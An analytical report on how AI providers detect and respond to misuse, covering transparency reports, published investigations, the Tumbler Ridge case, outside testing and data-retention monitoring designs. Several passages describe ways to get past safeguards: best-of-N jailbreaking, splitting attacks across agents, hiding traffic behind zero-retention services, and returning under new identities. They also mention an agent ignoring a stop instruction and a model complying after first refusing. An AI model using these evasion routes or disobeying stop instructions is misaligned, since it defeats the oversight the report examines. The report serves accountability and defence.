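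OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the services covered as ChatGPT, its search feature, the customised chatbots called GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of Sora. It does not list the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. Neither report would count a visitor's misuse of the hardware chain's assistant.

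Even for ChatGPT, the counts are easy to misread. OpenAI counts two actions when it removes a piece of content and closes the account behind it. It also groups warnings with suspensions, so the total for that category includes people who never lost access. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable between services or periods.

In its report for 2024, OpenAI described more fully how people and software divided the work. It said that trained staff typically identified, through manual review, the individual violations that could lead to an account's termination. Software tracked each account's violations and sent warnings automatically, and a person reviewed appeals. This is more reassuring than the description of the API procedure for GPT-5, which mentions no human review before a customer loses access. Both descriptions may be right, because the 2024 one covers ChatGPT and other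 services for individual users.

The same report's section on accuracy and "possible rate of error" gives no error rate. OpenAI instead reported that a new moderation model performed 42% better than its predecessor on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This summarises how well a classifier combines precision and sensitivity at different thresholds. A rise from 0.50 to 0.71 would be a 42% improvement, as would a rise from 0.60 to 0.85. The 42% figure does not show how many harmful conversations the model missed or how many innocent users it flagged.

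OpenAI will soon have to disclose more because the EU designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, including assessing the risks its service creates for minors, elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI must undergo independent audits and that approved researchers can request its data.

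How far these duties reach beyond search isn't settled. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The law's stricter tier applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users, and Anthropic's last published estimate put its services below that threshold.

### Who notices an operation first

The two companies also publish accounts of individual investigations. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had stopped more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. The companies report far fewer investigations than bans, which number in the millions, because each investigation takes much longer than a ban and they publish only some of them. Anthropic says that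 its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse."

Anthropic explains how it found each of nine influence operations, in which people used Claude to produce covert political propaganda. It credits its internal detections for two, outside tips for two, and investigations by its own staff for the other five. Some of those investigations may have started with a classifier's flag, so these counts don't show how much the classifiers contributed.

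One of the tips came from OpenAI, which had noticed a returning offender on its own platform. Anthropic then investigated suspicious activity in Kenya and found an account that was producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like the views of ordinary citizens. It also found that the same person used the same method to advertise retail brands. It found no sign of government involvement. Anthropic mentions "several sessions" but doesn't say when the activity began or whether the person had a business account.

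The other tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. It led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in Bangui who was using Claude to write material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of the text looked like the work of a local journalist. The investigators could recognise it as part of a Russian operation partly because outsiders had already traced the station's funding and could confirm who was involved.

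LKM Company, a French advertising agency, is a clearer example of a business misusing the model. It used a single Claude account to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic found the account during its wider investigations of the region. The investigators connected the sites by their shared hosting and by nearly identical articles that the sites published within three minutes of each other one day in September 2025. Much of this evidence was on the public web, so a reviewer reading prompts would not have seen it.

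The agency published at least 8,913 articles before the ban, though few real people seem to have read them. Anthropic describes the ban as an early disruption, but its report covers only operations stopped from December 2025 onwards, so at least eleven weeks passed between the September articles and the ban.

### A blocked request and a hidden platform

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Staff investigated further after noticing that the work was to take place at a military research institute. Otherwise the case might have ended with the block, since such work can also help develop vaccines and the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

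Anthropic's investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which hid the content. Its developers also had accounts not covered by ZDR. Anthropic writes that the blocked request "would have normally been routed through" the platform, so investigators may have seen it only because it came by another route.

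The classifier flagged the request, and people linked it to an institution, then to the platform, and then to the networks that carried the platform's traffic. Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been running.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks. A table of enforcement totals would show this case as a number of successful bans, but the operator was back within days. Within weeks the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with ZDR. They also began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

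### Harm that no single conversation reveals

The same report describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. Users paid to keep talking. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which helped persuade users that everyone else was real.

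The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app. A reviewer could have read an entire flirtatious conversation without learning that the user believed the other party was human, or was paying to chat. Staff had to look at the whole deployment to see the fraud. Anthropic's investigators examined the developers' documentation and found that the apps hid features during app store review.

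OpenAI's old production review might have raised doubts about such a product. A dishonest studio would have lied on the form, but a reviewer could have compared its answers with the advertisements.

Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the studio or how long the apps had been running. The studio reached Claude through resellers that rotated between accounts, not as a customer under its own name. Anthropic often catches such accounts by detecting signs of resale, which doesn't require anyone to understand the conversations. The company may therefore have noticed the suspicious accounts first and discovered the dating fraud later.

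In other cases the account belongs to a real business that has done nothing wrong. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking political parties, media outlets and think tanks using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so they would have looked like a legitimate company's traffic. The activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 targets. Anthropic says it detected the campaign after considerable damage, but doesn't say how.

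### OpenAI's links to known attackers

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose Chinese-speaking owners wrote deceptive emails and worked on malicious software. The accounts overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described publicly. At least one owner had registered with an email address reportedly also used to send fraudulent messages.

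The investigators recognised similarities between code the group had requested and malware the security firms had been tracking. A general content reviewer would probably lack the technical knowledge to do this. OpenAI does not say when the activity began, or whether the firms' reports started the investigation or helped to identify the group later. The accounts it describes were on ChatGPT, so the case is weak evidence about how well OpenAI monitors its business customers.

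Many requests in these investigations looked harmless, such as translating a text or correcting a program. OpenAI calls this a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. That is sensible, but investigators then need the account's history and often information from outside the company. The abuse logs lack that history for API customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

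### Cases without a denominator

The investigations are strong evidence that trained people can uncover serious misuse that software alone would have missed or misunderstood. Both companies have an interest in publishing their successes, but Anthropic also includes some embarrassing details. It admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against Chinese security agencies that were monitoring dissidents. In one case Claude refused a request, then complied after further prompting, and in another it helped across many sessions without intervention. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks before the company found the account.

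Anthropic eventually discovered those failures. To judge how many remain undiscovered, we would need to know how thoroughly its staff searched. The closest evidence is a search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls "adversarial state institutions", which found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't state how many accounts it searched, how many of the projects caused concern, or how many it already knew about.

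Neither threat report gives the number of business customers investigators examined, conversations they read, or investigations that found nothing. The 40 networks OpenAI reported could be most of the serious operations on its service or a small fraction of them.

Outside tips could partly show how much a provider's staff miss. The provider could record whether its staff had already found each operation that outsiders report. If they had found 15 of the last 20, that would be encouraging, but outsiders mostly notice operations that leave public traces. A fraud inside one company's private system might never produce a tip. Anthropic's report describes two tips that led the company to discover influence operations, but doesn't give the number of other tips about accounts it had already banned.

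## What individual cases and outside tests reveal

Providers choose which investigations to publish, but lawsuits and journalists can expose decisions that a provider might have kept to itself. One was OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's software had flagged the account eight months before the killings, and the company banned her after staff reviewed it.

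This was a consumer account, which a provider can usually follow more easily than a business customer's traffic. The abuse monitoring found the right person, and the dispute is mostly about what OpenAI should have done next.

### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI described the events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, sixteen days after the shooting. In it, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected the user's account in June 2025 and that it then went to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI closed the account for breaching its usage policy but made no referral because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

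The Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The staff understood that the conversations were about violence and considered calling the police.

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees took part in that discussion. *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, states that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days and that management decided against alerting the police. Fortune (2026) summarises the same report but attributes the decision to the group of employees. The outcome of the lawsuits depends partly on which version is right.

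After the ban, Van Rootselaar set up a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Software flags the account; staff review it; OpenAI bans the user and does not tell police | OpenAI's account |
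| June 2025 | About a dozen employees discuss alerting police | Wall Street Journal report |
| June 2025 | Investigators recommend telling police, and public relations officials overrule them | Plaintiffs' allegation; OpenAI denies that public relations played a part |
| After the ban | The user opens a second account, which OpenAI does not connect to her | OpenAI's account |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting | Canadian authorities |
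| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI tells the Canadian government that it would now refer the first account | O'Leary's letter |
| April 2026 | Families of seven victims sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Court filings |
| 2 September 2026 | People present at the shooting file 30 more complaints | Court filings |
| 21 September 2026 | British Columbia announces its own lawsuit | Attorney General's statement |
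| 3 December 2026 | A judge orders the release of most of the chat logs on 8 December | Court ruling |

The first account would count as a success under the coverage formula because OpenAI's rules let staff read the conversations, the software flagged them, and the reviewers recognised a breach. But the formula doesn't cover what happens next, and a provider can find a dangerous user without preventing the harm.

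OpenAI failed to recognise that the second account belonged to a returning user. Its ordinary classifiers may also have failed, since they should have had a new chance to flag her if she was still writing about violence. O'Leary promises better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks on the software's thresholds for violent activity, but does not say whether anything in the second account had been flagged.

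### What the plaintiffs allege

The families who sued in April accuse OpenAI of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the flagged conversations "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). If that is true, the human review worked as intended until somebody overruled the team's recommendation.

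The plaintiffs in the September complaints allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, rejected the recommendation, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). One complaint alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision with Altman's approval. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it at first hand.

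Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say what the investigators recommended. Their recommendation matters more for judging the review than whether Lehane was involved, because a company can overrule its investigators for bad reasons without involving public relations.

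Bond also spoke to Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024. Marple objects that only those who profit from the technology examine AI companies' safety systems. He knows this kind of work, but he worked there before the June 2025 decision, so his criticism is about the lack of independent scrutiny and is not evidence of what happened in this case.

British Columbia's lawsuit makes the narrower claim that OpenAI failed to notify law enforcement of threats on its platform. Omid (2026) reports in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* that Attorney General Niki Sharma compared the lawsuit to the province's previous cases against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies. OpenAI had already asked the California court to dismiss the earlier lawsuits there. Proctor (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge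 shooting* that the company's lawyers argue any legal action belongs in British Columbia.

Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but OpenAI still maintains that the account did not meet the reporting threshold in force in June 2025.

### What the chat logs could settle

OpenAI tried to keep the conversations sealed, citing the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American law on the disclosure of electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request, noting that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her order withholds conversations about weapons and explosives while the two sides work out how to submit them under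 seal.

The logs will let outsiders judge for themselves the evidence the reviewers had, which is very rare. To do so fairly, they will have to separate the messages sent before the ban from those sent from the second account. If the most alarming messages came from the second account, the June decision looks more defensible and the failure to notice that account looks worse.

Outsiders will also know that the user went on to kill somebody, which the reviewers did not. Novelists, frightened students and teenagers trying to be shocking also describe shootings to chatbots, and a message can seem like an obvious warning once its author has killed somebody. A fairer test would mix these logs with those of other users whom OpenAI banned for violent content in the same month, and ask experienced threat assessors to pick out the ones they would refer.

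The plaintiffs would need internal messages and testimony to learn who said what inside OpenAI, because the logs will not show it. They may never get that evidence if the court dismisses the cases.

### A looser threshold

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's June 2025 standard for referring accounts as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company has since made its criteria more flexible to allow for the possibility that a user is dangerous without having discussed a target, a weapon and a time. O'Leary writes that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

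The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the company must either now count quite distant threats as "imminent" or have concluded that reviewers cannot tell how distant a threat is. In both cases, two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the same conversation meets the standard.

OpenAI appears to have begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. O'Leary's letter, written in late February, dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", and Global News asked the company for the exact date. If the new criteria were in force by December 2025, for example, staff could have applied them to accounts they had already banned, and might have referred this one to the police in time. That depends on how much of the new protocol existed by then. Some of it may have come later, since O'Leary credits "continued learnings" for the judgement that OpenAI would now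 refer the account.

In March, Solomon asked OpenAI for a review of this kind, in which it would reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP (Osman, 2026). OpenAI would not comment on the request. The results would be useful beyond this case, because the number of old cases that staff would now refer directly measures how far the threshold has moved.

A looser threshold sends more harmless people to the police, as an invented example shows. Suppose staff review 50,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 10 of them belong to people who will attack somebody. A strict rule that refers 8 of the 10 and 1% of the others produces about 508 referrals. A looser rule that refers 9 of the 10 and 5% of the others produces about 2,509. The police learn of one more attacker, but they also receive about 2,000 more referrals of people who would not have attacked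 anyone, and may have less time to spend on each. Geist, a Canadian commentator, called for more transparency from AI companies instead of more reporting to the police.

### How OpenAI now describes its referrals

In April 2026 OpenAI described how flagged content can lead to a report to the police. Trained reviewers look at the content along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or send it for closer human review. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

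Only a "limited subset" of cases reaches the in-depth investigation. The first reviewer's decision therefore matters in the same way as the first classifier's, because the experts never see a case dismissed at that stage. OpenAI has not published how many cases reach each step, how long each step takes or how often a senior employee overrules an investigator.

OpenAI has published one figure for its referrals to law enforcement. It made more than 200 from July to September 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no total for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. Without an earlier total, readers can't tell whether referrals rose or fell. They also can't compare the figure with the number of users whom staff considered referring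 but did not, a group that included Van Rootselaar.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. In one, police in Brazil arrested a farmer over conversations about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If those dates are right, police arrested him around 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was describing.

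The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the missing replies could help either side. They might show that the chatbot had proposed a piece of fiction, or that it had tried to talk the man down and he had persisted. The referral may well have saved a child's life, but the case also shows that a referral can put somebody in custody for weeks before any court has decided whether the threat was real.

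OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to including particular figures. Referrals by country and the outcomes that police report back would help, but the most informative figure might be how many users OpenAI banned for violence and chose not to refer.

OpenAI is also giving software more to do before any referral. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. This could interrupt someone in a dangerous state of mind sooner than a human reviewer would, but it could also send them to another service that has no record of their history.

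### If the account had belonged to a business customer's user

If Van Rootselaar had written the same messages to a companionship app that another company had built on OpenAI's API, OpenAI's classifiers might still have flagged them, but its reviewers would probably not have had the user's name or email address. To identify the user to the police, OpenAI would have had to ask the app's developer, who might have been slow to answer or might not have known who the user was either.

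A ban would also have been harder to enforce. OpenAI failed to connect two accounts on its own consumer service, where it controls the registration process. It would have been less likely to connect two end users of two different customers.

Staff also could not easily have gone back to the case when the criteria changed, because OpenAI normally keeps API logs for only 30 days and would have deleted the text from June 2025 by August. Solomon's request to reconsider a year of flagged messages makes sense for ChatGPT, but staff would have little left to read for much of the business traffic.

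The app's developer, who knows more about the user, might have been better able than OpenAI to notice and report a real threat. But a small developer is unlikely to employ threat assessors and may assume that OpenAI is already watching.

### Why notorious cases give no rate

The Tumbler Ridge case became public because people died. According to Bond, plaintiffs had filed more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms before the September complaints. In all these cases, plaintiffs start from an injury and work back to the conversations. If OpenAI's staff correctly decided against a referral in 1,000 other cases, no court would hear about them.

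The case is strong evidence that a review can find the right account and still fail to prevent the harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also reveals little about harm that leaves no identifiable victim, such as the harm from an assistant that routinely gives slightly dangerous advice. Finding that kind of harm requires a deliberate search.

### Testing customers' products from outside

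Anyone can test a publicly available product by using it as an ordinary visitor would. A consumer group could ask the hardware chain's assistant which cleaning products give off dangerous fumes, then pose as a child or press for more detail than a shop should give. The group wouldn't need permission to read logs and wouldn't see other visitors' messages. It would also see the finished product, including any filters the chain had added, whereas the provider's staff see only the text that passes through the model.

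One bad answer shows that a product can fail, but testers need a larger sample to estimate how many products fail. They can automate most of the work. One program collects products from a public directory, another sends questions to each one, and a language model compares the answers with the provider's usage policy. Each step affects the result, as some invented figures show.

The choice of products to test matters most. Suppose a directory lists 100,000 assistants, and testers search it for words that suggest risky uses. They find 1,000 assistants, of which 600 break a rule. The failure rate is 60% for those 1,000, but only about 2.6% for the whole directory if 2% of the other 99,000 break a rule. Searching by keyword is a sensible way to find offenders, but a headline that "60% of AI assistants" break the rules would overstate the rate by a factor of more than 20.

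The number of questions testers ask also changes the reported failure rate. If an assistant gives a forbidden answer to 5% of difficult questions, a tester who asks one question has a 5% chance of catching it. With 10 questions the chance is 40%, and with 50 it is 92%. Two studies could therefore report very different failure rates for identical products because one used more questions. A rate per answer is easier to compare, provided both studies use similar questions.

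Asking more questions also gives the judging model more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable answers, and its mistakes are independent, then an assistant that answers 50 questions acceptably has a 39% chance of having at least one answer rejected. A study that fails a product for a single bad answer would therefore wrongly fail many products whose answers were all acceptable. Having people read every rejected answer would remove most of these errors. They would also have to read some of the answers that passed to find bad ones the judge missed.

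Testers should put the same questions to the provider's model without any customer's instructions. If the hardware chain's assistant and the plain model both explain how to make a poisonous gas, the provider should change the model. The chain may also be careless, but closing its account would leave every other customer with the same problem. If only the assistant gives the explanation, the chain's instructions are the more likely cause, and the provider should talk to the chain.

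### From failing products to missed enforcement

Outside testers find only the products that are still available, so they can't tell from the share that fail how much the provider's review has missed. If they find 100 offending assistants, the provider may have already removed 900 others, catching 90% of the total, or it may have removed none. To know which, outsiders would need the provider's count of removals for the same kind of product under the same rules. They can't use totals of banned accounts instead, because those mix many kinds of offence.

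A failed test also does not show that anyone has used the assistant harmfully. The tester may have asked something no real visitor would, in which case the provider's staff would have no such conversation to find. An assistant could pass every test and still help a fraudster whose requests look like office work, or deceive its users about something the testers did not think to ask. For example, Anthropic's investigators found dating apps that presented Claude as real people, and a tester who checked those apps only for forbidden topics might have rated them well.

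Outside tests are probably most useful for challenging the provider. A tester could send it the offending products and ask when its own staff had first noticed each one. Open cases on most of them would be a good defence, but a provider that had noticed none would have trouble blaming bad luck, especially if the tester had used ordinary questions. The tester could try the same products again a month later to see whether they had changed, and whether any that disappeared had come back under another name.

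Testing can cause trouble for the customer, too. The provider's classifiers can't distinguish a consumer group's 50 questions about poison from 50 attempts at misuse by somebody on the hardware chain's website. If the chain sends no safety identifiers, OpenAI may hold the whole business responsible. A test can also show whether the classifiers respond, but only the provider and perhaps the chain will know the result, so testers who want to learn about the monitoring as well as the product need one of them to cooperate.

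Outsiders cannot test many deployments this way. They can question an assistant on a public website or buy a subscription or a device, but they cannot access a bank's system for sorting invoices or the program that ranks a company's job applicants. The people those systems affect may not know that a model is involved. Some of these businesses also have zero data retention, so neither the provider's reviewers nor outside testers can see what their models do.

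## Monitoring designs that take the provider's staff out of the review

For businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's software ordinarily scores each request as it arrives, blocks the worst ones and discards the text. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that this was no longer enough for their most capable models. Both now offer systems in which software looks for patterns across many requests, and the customer's own staff read what it flags.

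### What a check on one request misses

In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, 300 versions have a 95% chance of at least one success. A classifier that scores each request separately could block 299 of them and still fail, because the blocked attempts don't affect how it scores the next one.

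A provider could deal with much of the repeated rewording by counting each account's blocked requests, which doesn't require storing any text, so rewording is a fairly weak argument for keeping conversations. The argument is stronger when no single request would be flagged. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. For example, an account might ask on Monday how a company formats its email addresses, then on Thursday ask for a copy of that company's login page. The second request makes the first more suspicious, but a system that doesn't store text would no longer have the first.

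Attackers can also split the work between accounts or agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each agent, viewed alone, might have appeared to be doing routine technical work.

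A change in behaviour may reveal that a key has been stolen. Suppose an insurer has used its key to summarise claims during office hours for a year, and then someone starts using it to test other companies' servers at three in the morning. A security firm might send the same requests legitimately, so the software needs some record of the insurer's normal use to recognise the difference.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the risk, which involves no attacker, that an agent carries on after its user has told it to stop. The instruction and the disobedience are in different exchanges.

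Keeping text for a month doesn't expose every slow campaign. If someone sends one request every ten days, a 30-day window will never contain more than three or four of them.

### Anthropic's rule of June 2026

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs from what it calls "covered models" to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the first were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

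The rule affected organisations with ZDR. They could go on using older models as before, but to use Fable they had to set up a workspace with retention turned on. Nothing changed for consumers or for businesses on standard terms, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Anthropic says none of its personnel can read the retained conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers may open one, and only through a controlled route, for example after the software has flagged it. The system records each access in a tamper-proof log, and reviewers can't suppress the entry. It deletes conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get records of who has had access.

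These controls are tighter than any Anthropic has published for its ordinary business traffic. The log would help a customer find out whether a curious employee had looked at its prompts. It wouldn't show how many flags nobody opened, or whether reviewers correctly judged the ones they did open.

### Whose computers hold the data

The June terms under which AWS passed Fable 5 customers' data to Anthropic no longer apply. AWS customers now choose a setting called "aws_review", which keeps the traffic on Bedrock and lets Amazon's staff read it. AWS says the setting exists because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, though Anthropic accepts Amazon's staff as the reviewers.

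Data probably stays with Google too, despite the older sentence on Google Cloud's page about sharing it with Anthropic. According to Pogorelec's account of the newer monitoring system, Google runs the safeguards in its own environment for the version of Claude it manages.

On Microsoft's Foundry, where Anthropic handles the data itself, a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) has to create a separate Azure subscription to use the covered models. According to an answer on the Microsoft Learn forum, the zero-retention guarantees for OpenAI's models on Azure don't apply to Claude.

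Dividing the data this way makes the rule less useful for its stated purpose, because Anthropic wants to connect requests across accounts, but Amazon and Google now hold part of the traffic.

### Why regulated customers objected

Many businesses had chosen Bedrock because the developers of its models never saw customers' data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that Bedrock had passed customers' legal and security checks because of this guarantee. Under the June terms, Anthropic became another company handling their data. Regulated businesses would have to amend contracts, update their lists of data processors and reassess the legal basis for each use.

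InfoQ collected several customers' reactions from Reddit. One handled health data and could not legally share it without a special agreement, which it had with AWS but not with Anthropic. A German customer called the requirement "a deal breaker". Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out that American authorities could demand data held by an American company. He also objected to how AWS introduced the change. The setting that allowed sharing went live in the same minute as the models, and its activity was recorded in a different log from the rest of Bedrock's activity. A company's existing alarms might not have gone off if an employee turned it on.

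A few Reddit comments can't show how widespread the objections were, but larger organisations had them too. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the terms. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

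Some of these customers objected to where the data went, a concern that AWS's later change largely resolved. Others didn't want an outsider reading it, regardless of where it was stored. Many customers told Anthropic that the reviewer had to be one of their own people, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports or information that could move a share price. A bank advising on a secret merger, for example, can't show the file to an outsider even if the access is logged.

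### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its answer on 1 September 2026. It had developed *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS) with more than 100 customers.

EFS stores a customer's prompts and outputs in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody is using stolen or leaked credentials. When they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from the customer's storage or through an API and feed it into the system it uses for other security alerts. The team can then look up the conversations and decide what to do.

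Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer could keep the data in its own storage and still let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged items. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data.

EFS has launched, but only as a public beta for eligible organisations. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 23 November. The next day, *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that Anthropic had deployed EFS with its first customers. According to Pogorelec, it works for customers who buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock and in Google's own version of Claude, the cloud company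 runs the monitoring software, but its employees can't read the conversations either.

While they waited, eligible customers could use Fable with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications. AWS says this arrangement on Bedrock ends on 31 December 2026. Anthropic can withdraw it at any time, and its usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply.

This temporary exemption let some customers go without storage for months, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument, when it announced EFS, that effective detection "requires storing data for a meaningful period of time". Anthropic may have judged that a bank's internal use carried little risk, or it may have feared losing the bank to a competitor. Certain products built on Claude can also extend the exemption to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. This kind of indirect access has already caused trouble,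 since the hidden platform that Anthropic's investigators uncovered had used a service with ZDR.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed its own system, *Private Safety Processing* (PSP), on 19 August. As in EFS, software looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. The main difference is that the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff don't see the text, even when the software has flagged it.

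In August, OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers and planned to publish a technical white paper in September. Its guide to data controls now lists three related arrangements with easily confused names and refers to the white paper for some of the detail.

*ZDR with Private Safety Processing* is the version described above. The customer must set up its own storage and meet further technical requirements.

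*Private Retention with Private Safety Processing*, previously called "Eyes Off", stores the content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. Staff may not read the logs unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose this arrangement on a customer that has an ordinary exemption by telling it in writing beforehand that a particular model no longer qualifies. For its Responses and Decisions APIs, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. Software could find misuse in the sample that the first classifiers missed, but no OpenAI employee can check whether its findings are correct.

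*Safety Retention* lets OpenAI's staff read some customers' content again. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm, it can withdraw a particular customer's exemption for certain models. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and its employees may read it. OpenAI also promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. That notice is fair to an honest business and useful to one with a thief on its network, but it also gives a dishonest business the chance to stop or move to another provider. OpenAI couldn't then review the business's earlier prompts, because it never kept them under ZDR.

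Private Retention and Safety Retention apply only to the chat completions, responses and decisions APIs, not to image generation or live voice. Customers with a healthcare agreement can send patient data under either arrangement, which addresses one of the complaints about Fable on Bedrock.

The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's. The EFS row assumes that the customer has turned on all three options.

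| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who holds the keys | What the developer receives | Who may read a flagged item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, direct purchase | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the customer if eligible | The content | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, Bedrock | AWS | No customer keys yet | No content | AWS reviewers |
| EFS | Customer | Customer | No content; no separate signal announced | Customer's staff |
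| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Customer | Customer | Alert category and severity | Customer's staff |
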